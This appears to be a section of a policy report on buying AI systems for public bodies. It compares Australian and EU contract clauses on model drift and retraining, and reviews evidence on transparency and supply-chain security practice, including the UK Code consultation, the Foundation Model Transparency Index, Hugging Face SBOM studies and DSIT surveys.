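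The template offers one set of AI clauses for off-the-shelf products and another for systems that the supplier builds or adapts for the buyer. Only the second set mentions drift. It requires the supplier's testing and monitoring to ensure that the system is fit for its intended use, "including identifying hallucinations or model drift" (clause 46.2). The quoted words are marked as text for the buyer to adapt, so a buyer can also delete them. A supplier of off-the-shelf products must still test and monitor its system in line with the technical standard, which gives the buyer an indirect basis for raising drift.

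The agency should define drift in the contract. The Australian Government Solicitor, which helped to write the model clauses, explains hallucinations and model drift together in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) model clauses* (2025). It describes flawed training data "or other factors" leading to "inaccurate or nonsensical outputs". That description fits a chatbot that invents a benefit rule better than a fraud detector whose training data was sound but is now out of date. A supplier relying on it could say it had checked the detector for nonsensical scores and found none, even if the detector had drifted.

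For built or adapted systems, an optional clause requires reports on the training data, every three months by default (clause 48.1). The reports must state the data's source and collection dates, and include an audit trail "showing assigned custody and traced accountabilities for any flaws". Another optional clause lets the agency inspect the data or samples of it. Neither clause requires hashes, so the agency should also require them in each report.

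None of the template's suggested service levels for cloud services, which include 99.5% monthly uptime and a response to major failures within an hour, measures accuracy. The example indicators in the G7 list have the same weakness. The agency could add the share of fraud caught as a service level. The supplier would then have to reduce its price whenever the model fell short, without the agency having to terminate the contract.

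Buyers who use the off-the-shelf clauses also need to correct some cross-references. The template tells them to delete the set of clauses they do not need, but the off-the-shelf clause on approving a change of underlying model refers to requests under clause 44.3, which is in the deleted set. The clauses on fairness and on destroying data have the same fault.

The agency can also add the terms that the 2026 supply chain guidance suggests: an SBOM for AI or equivalent documentation, audit rights and continuity requirements. The simplest way to add the SBOM is to put its format and update schedule in the statement of requirements, which many of the template's clauses refer to.

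techpartner.news' *DMP2's Software and Cloud module updated to combat ambiguity, unclear guidance* reports that buyers and suppliers consulted on the government's digital marketplace wanted clearer terms, stronger AI obligations and practical advice on enforcing them. The Digital Transformation Agency responded by strengthening the marketplace's AI clauses and clarifying who is responsible for what.

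### When a supplier retrains the model

The Australian template and the EU clauses treat routine updates very differently, for example when a supplier retrains a hosted fraud model every month on new verdicts.

The Australian clauses define "Continuous Modification" to expressly include "retraining the AI Model". The supplier must notify the agency of such a change "at least 90 days prior to the proposed date" and describe its possible effects (clause 32.5). Each new version must also pass the same acceptance tests as the original. The EU clauses require updated documentation "at least with every Substantial Modification". A modification is substantial only if it was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

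To describe the effects accurately, the Australian supplier would have to train each version at least three months before release. Its newest verdicts would be at least three months old when the model went live, which is a serious drawback when fraudsters change their methods quickly. With monthly updates, about three notices would be pending at any time. The agency would also have to keep testing, because acceptance tests under one of the government's standard contracts last 45 days by default.

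The 90-day notice rule also covers error corrections, but another clause requires the supplier to fix faults within a number of business days set by the buyer, so the supplier could hardly comply with both. The agency should exempt urgent repairs and security fixes, and could shorten the notice for retraining that follows an agreed plan. A supplier that builds on another company's hosted model would need that company to promise more than 90 days' notice.

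Under the EU model clauses, the supplier could describe the monthly retraining in its original assessment and then retrain without advance notice. It would still have to test each version to know whether the system complies. If it started using a data source that was not in the plan, and accuracy fell below the agreed level, it would have to reassess the system and update the documents. The clauses do not require it to warn the agency first, so the agency might learn of the change only after the new version had scored thousands of claims.

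A breach is easier to prove in Australia. The agency could send the same 200 reference claims to the hosted model every day. If the scores changed on 3 March 2027 and the supplier had given no notice by 3 December 2026, the agency would have good evidence of a breach without having to show that the model got worse. For the chatbot, whose answers vary by chance, the agency would need repeated tests and probably the supplier's own release records, which an optional audit clause may help it obtain. As soon as the agency believes the supplier "may have breached" the contract, it can demand a plan to put things right, which the supplier must produce within five days. But to terminate over the update itself, the agency must find that the change materially reduced the service or made it unfit for purpose, and then give the supplier time to fix it.

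In the EU, the agency could use the changed scores to show that something had changed, but it would also have to show that the original assessment did not foresee the change and that the system either no longer complied or had a new purpose. To show this, it needs the supplier's assessment, which it should obtain on delivery, and results from the old and new versions on the same held-back claims. The supplier must cooperate with audits and provide all the information needed to demonstrate compliance.

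The agency may audit once a year or after a substantial modification. If the supplier denies that a change was substantial, the agency may have to use its annual audit to find out. The agency normally pays for the auditor and the supplier's reasonable costs, but it does not have to reimburse the supplier if the audit reveals a breach. A supplier that does not repair the defects by the deadline in the audit report is automatically in default.

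## How far suppliers and public bodies follow the guidance

Large AI developers publish little about their training data, and most British businesses do not review the security risks their suppliers pose. It is harder to find out how many organisations monitor their models for drift, because they usually keep drift reports internal.

Four kinds of evidence bear on the question, and some prove much more than others:

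| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement, such as a reply to a consultation | An organisation likes the idea | Whether it has done anything |
| Published documents, such as model cards | A supplier has disclosed certain facts | Whether the facts are true, and what customers receive in private |
| Surveys of practice | What staff believe their organisation does | Whether it does this, and how well |
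| Outside audits | What an auditor found in the records | Whether other organisations are similar |

The fraud model's supplier could support the UK Code in a consultation, publish a model card and say in a survey that it tracks its data, yet still fail to tell an auditor which files went into version 2.0.

### The 80% support in the UK consultation

The 80% support for the UK Code comes from a consultation held between May and August 2024. According to DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), 123 organisations and individuals replied, and 116 of them answered the question about the overall plan. Of these, 80% (about 93 respondents) agreed with it, 11% disagreed and 9% did not know. Some of those who agreed were trade bodies that spoke for many members.

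Respondents were asked whether they agreed with writing a voluntary code and turning it into a global standard. A developer that feared legislation had good reason to agree, whether or not it planned to follow the code. Some who disagreed wanted stricter rules and asked the government to make the requirements mandatory immediately.

The government did not publish the Code until January 2025, so nobody could have been following it when respondents answered. They saw a draft with 12 principles, and the final Code has 13. Of the 107 who answered the question on detail, 45% thought the draft gave organisations enough to improve security, 32% did not, and 23% did not know. DSIT calls the 45% a majority, although it is less than half. Even among those who said yes, the most common comment was a request for more detail.

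Respondents who supported a principle did not necessarily support its wording. The principle on supply chains, which covers much of what suppliers should disclose, had the lowest support, at 83%. After the consultation, the government weakened the provision on restoring a known good state from a requirement to a recommendation. It also made sharing documentation with system operators a recommendation, because some developers might find it complex, but it strengthened the provision on releasing hashes from a recommendation to a requirement.

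### What the largest developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 large AI developers on how much they tell the public. It used 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use.

The researchers asked 23 companies to report on themselves, and seven agreed. For six others, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, the researchers collected public information with help from an AI agent, and they left out the remaining ten. Two people scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then object or supply more information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

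The final average was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the history of the index, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The results for the topics closest to the security guidance were:

| Topic | Average | What the indicators cover |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring data | 31% | Main sources of public, licensed, user, human-made and synthetic data |
| Properties of the data | 15% | Size, languages, subjects, outside access, and whether others could recreate the data |
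| Monitoring after release | 43% | Bug bounties, other policies on outside testing, incident reports, work with governments, user feedback |
| Release | 69% | Change logs, versioning, terms of use and similar information |

Eight of the 13 companies scored zero for disclosing the properties of their data. None adequately disclosed how much its training and test data overlapped, so buyers cannot tell how much of a published test score comes from memorised answers. Seven companies named the models from which they derived their own.

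The 43% for monitoring does not measure drift monitoring. A company could earn all seven points by paying people who find flaws, publishing its incidents and collecting feedback, without comparing current inputs with earlier ones. The release indicators are more useful for the benefits agency's chatbot. All 13 companies publish a change log, but six (Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) had no published protocol for numbering and retiring versions. If the chatbot used a model from one of those six, the agency could read what had changed but might not know how long its approved version would stay available.

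A company can also score high without doing everything the guidance asks. The indicators on data sources cover only the five largest of each type, and none of the definitions mentions hashes or checks for poisoning. A company can earn a point by explaining that it lacks the information and naming who has it. A company with a low score may still keep good records but show them only to customers.

The average was 58 in 2024, but most of the fall could come from changes to the index. Wan and colleagues made several indicators stricter, and 55 of the 100 were new. Only nine stayed the same. Participation also fell. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) states that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before.

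The Israeli developer AI21 Labs raised its score on the index from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025, but its disclosure was uneven. In 2024 it published the computing power and energy used for its model and the resulting carbon emissions, but in 2025 it did not. That year it earned 92% of the points for describing how it acquired its data and none for describing the data's properties. A buyer could therefore learn where the data came from but not how much there was or which languages it was in. Nineteen of the company's points came from its exchanges with the researchers after the first scoring, so the index partly measures how much effort a company puts into replying.

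The index covers models that were current in May 2025, and the main developers have since released newer ones. A later review by Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, examined more than 150 documents on how 13 developers report their models' use and effects, and also found large differences between companies. Smith (2026) explains in *Report on foundation model impacts released* that a few companies lead and the rest have been slow to share information. The public knows more than before about how people use the models, but not about how common serious incidents are.

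### Model and dataset records on public repositories

Most models on Hugging Face come from smaller developers and individuals, who rarely name their training data in a form that software can search. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the labels on 1,922,385 models. Only 7.1% had a label identifying a training dataset, and 29.6% had one identifying the model they were based on. The second figure is harder to interpret because a model trained from scratch has no base model.

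Popular models have better records. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, studied 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each, about 3% of those on the site. They used a free tool from OWASP, a software security organisation, to turn each model's public information into an SBOM for AI. The results included:

| Information | Share of SBOMs |
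|---|---|
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Training datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Research paper | 13.50% |
| Safety risks | 9.76% |
| A description that is more than filler | 0.22% |

The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and all models scored between 46 and 69. These scores make the documentation look better than it was, because 20 points are for basic fields, such as the file format and serial number, which every SBOM in the study had. Nearly all the SBOMs had some text in the description field, but only 211 had a meaningful description, so a buyer who checked only that every field was filled in would have missed the problem.

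Some of the gaps probably come from the OWASP tool, which found test metrics for none of the 97,940 models. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face model cards and found evaluation metrics in more than 90 of them. The two samples differ, but not by enough to make 0% plausible. Erfan and colleagues accept that the tool's extraction method may affect which fields appear. They also measured what the tool could assemble from public pages, not SBOMs issued by the developers. The study is therefore good evidence that buyers cannot build a complete SBOM from public information, but weak evidence of what a supplier could provide under contract.

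Models with one kind of documentation tend to have others. Of the models with both a named dataset and a named research paper, 49% also had a description of their technical limitations, compared with 7% of those with neither. A buyer short of time could use a missing dataset name as a warning that other records are missing too.

Dataset documentation has similar gaps. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that descriptions of the contents and of earlier uses were very common, while warnings about unsuitable uses were rare. It found no information on how the creators managed older versions. The fraud model's supplier needed that information after the university's break-in to tell the February download from the one in May. The study suggests that creators often fill in a field when the repository's form prompts them to, so repositories could help by adding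 a field for older versions.

### What businesses report about their own practice

The best figures on organisations that use AI come from surveys commissioned by the British government, which also wrote the Code. For DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which the department funded with the Home Office, the research company Ipsos questioned a representative sample of British businesses, charities and educational institutions between August and December 2025.

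Of the businesses, 31% used AI, were adopting it or were considering it. Within that group, 24% had security practices for managing the risks of AI, which is about 7% of all the businesses. The figure covers any such practice, so a rule against pasting customers' details into a chatbot could count. It does not measure how many businesses monitor model drift or record where their data came from.

The figures on supplier checks are more specific, though they concern cyber security in general. Fifteen percent of businesses reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers, and 6% looked further down the supply chain. Reviews of immediate suppliers were more common in larger businesses, rising from 12% of those with fewer than ten staff to 48% of large ones. If the fraud model's supplier were a typical firm with fewer than ten staff, there would be about a one in eight chance that it had reviewed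 the risks from its own suppliers.

For DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024), IFF Research interviewed 350 businesses that used or planned to use AI, a year before the Code came out. Of them, 39% said they did not expect AI companies to build in particular security features, and 33% were unsure. Most of these firms were therefore not ready to ask a supplier for hashes or an SBOM.

In the same survey, 47% of the businesses already using AI had no security practices specifically for it and 13% were unsure, so about 40% had some. The 24% in the later survey is not evidence of a decline, because IFF deliberately interviewed more medium-sized and large businesses than a representative sample would include, and the 40% excludes firms that were only considering AI. The response rate was also low, at 3% of the businesses called.

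Companies that sell AI security services know the guidance much better. Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 50 of them between November 2025 and January 2026 for DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026). Of these, 92% knew the UK Code and 86% knew the European standard. Half said they referred to the Code when creating or selling services, and 16% used it when dealing with clients. Because these firms specialise in AI security, their answers cannot be assumed to represent ordinary developers or buyers. In the breaches survey, only 1% of businesses named the NCSC without prompting as a source of security advice.

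The security firms also rated their clients' interest in different services from 1 to 10. Secure development averaged 7.2, secure design 6.9, and a combined category of deployment, maintenance and end of life 6.2. Drift monitoring is part of maintenance, so the lower score is consistent with the suspicion that clients care less about a model once it is running. But only about 40 firms answered each question, and clients could be strongly interested in maintenance even though the combined score is lower.

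### What would count as evidence from public bodies

These surveys do not cover government departments, so their figures cannot be applied to the benefits agency. A department may have more security staff than a typical business, but it may also run older systems and have less freedom to change suppliers.

The White House memoranda require US agencies to monitor high-impact AI, but only an agency's records can show whether it does. At a webinar reported by MeriTalk, Jennifer Franks of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, stressed continuous monitoring and audit logs as ways to detect unexpected behaviour in AI. She was advising agencies and did not report how many of them do this.

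Public inventories, in which agencies list the AI systems they use, can help an auditor choose what to examine. But a "yes" under monitoring in the benefits agency's entry for the fraud model might mean monthly tests with a named person to receive the alarms, or a dashboard that nobody checks. The inventory will also omit any system the agency doesn't know about, such as a scoring model in its case management software that the supplier never mentioned.

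An auditor could pick 30 systems at random from the inventories and ask agencies for each system's latest drift results and its supplier's training data records. If agencies could produce both for 12 of the systems, the estimate for all listed systems would be 40%, with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. This rough estimate would be better evidence of practice than a much larger survey in which agencies reported their own compliance. To find unlisted systems, the auditor would also have to search contracts and software licences.

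The auditor should also check whether anyone used the documents. An agency can receive a model card when it signs a contract and never read the card. Better evidence of use is a decision that depended on the card, such as sending rural claims to staff because the card showed that the model performs badly on them.

### TS 104 216 and certification

A supplier can say that it conforms to EN 304 223, but buyers need an agreed way to check. ETSI has been working on TS 104 216, a conformance assessment specification that sets out how to judge whether an organisation meets each requirement in the standard.

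Without an agreed method, assessors could reach different verdicts on the same evidence. If the fraud model's supplier recorded only that its claims data came from a university, one assessor might accept this and another might insist on the web address and the date. An agreed method can specify which records to ask for and what is good enough to pass.

In January 2026 Wired-Gov, a British public sector news service, reported that the specification was still in development. In June the minister for AI told Parliament that work on an assessment method continued. So for at least the first six months after ETSI adopted the standard, a claim to conform to it relied on the supplier's own judgement or an assessor's own method.

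Even with a finished specification, suppliers could get certificates only if companies offered assessments. Buyers would also need assurance that the assessors were competent, usually through accreditation by a national body. A supplier that already offers a certificate for EN 304 223 should be able to say who carried out the assessment, what method they used, and which version of which system they assessed. A certificate for version 1.1 of the fraud model would not automatically cover version 2.0.

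Certification would also do little about drift unless the assessment went beyond the standard's requirements, which do not include checking for it.

### Why uptake is low and uneven

Organisations may ignore the guidance because it is voluntary. The transparency index gives this explanation some support. Companies in the same industry scored anywhere from 14 to 95, and Wan and colleagues conclude that the differences mostly reflect each company's priorities. IBM earned every point for data, which shows that disclosure is possible. Because no law made IBM disclose so much, its score also shows that legal force is not essential.

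It is less certain that binding rules would raise standards. Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored 11 points higher on average than the rest. But signing was voluntary, and the code appeared while the researchers were still collecting data, so it probably did not cause the difference. The AI Act obliges developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, with penalties due from August 2026. A future index could test the effect by comparing training-data scores from before and after that date. Half of the AI security firms DSIT surveyed thought legislation would help them expand their services, but these firms would profit from it.

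Evidence is mixed on whether cost stops small firms from following the guidance. Only 12% of the smallest businesses check their suppliers, compared with 48% of large ones, as one would expect if checks were expensive. DSIT suggests the reason may instead be that larger businesses have more complex supply chains and so more to check. In the transparency index, two start-ups, AI21 Labs and Writer, scored far higher than Google and Meta, so a lack of money or staff does not explain why the largest developers disclose so little. In the consultation, fewer than 15% of those who commented called certain principles too burdensome.

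The evidence is much stronger that suppliers and resellers lack information about the models they build on. Eight of 13 leading developers publish nothing about the properties of their data, and 93% of public models have no dataset label, so a company that adapts one of those models has little information to pass on. The spread of scores shows that some models are better documented.

IBM and Writer told the researchers that they, too, lack important information, in their case about how business customers use their models. When a model drifts, the developer may therefore never see the changed inputs, while the operator sees them but does not have the original training data.

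For SBOMs at least, missing records are a bigger problem than missing tools. Erfan and colleagues generated almost 100,000 SBOMs automatically, and most of the important empty fields were empty because nobody had recorded the information. Tools cannot recover an unrecorded download date, for example. The tools also failed to find any test metrics, which suggests that they need work too.

Several findings suggest that buyers do not ask suppliers about security. Most businesses in the 2024 survey expected no particular security features from AI companies or were unsure, and few businesses review their suppliers. Among the AI security firms, 70% said that more demand from clients would help them expand, while 51% said the same of legislation. These firms have a commercial interest in saying so, but the transparency index also suggests that client demand matters. The four developers that sell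 mainly to businesses averaged 68, more than double the average for companies that serve both businesses and consumers.

Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want to know more about a model's data and tests because they take on some of its risks. Four companies are too few to prove this, and Amazon, one of the four, scored only 39. One company refused to take part in the index, saying such transparency was not appropriate for firms that sell to businesses. Still, if demand does matter, public buyers could have more influence than the surveys suggest, because a government that asks every supplier the same questions gives them a reason to keep the answers ready.
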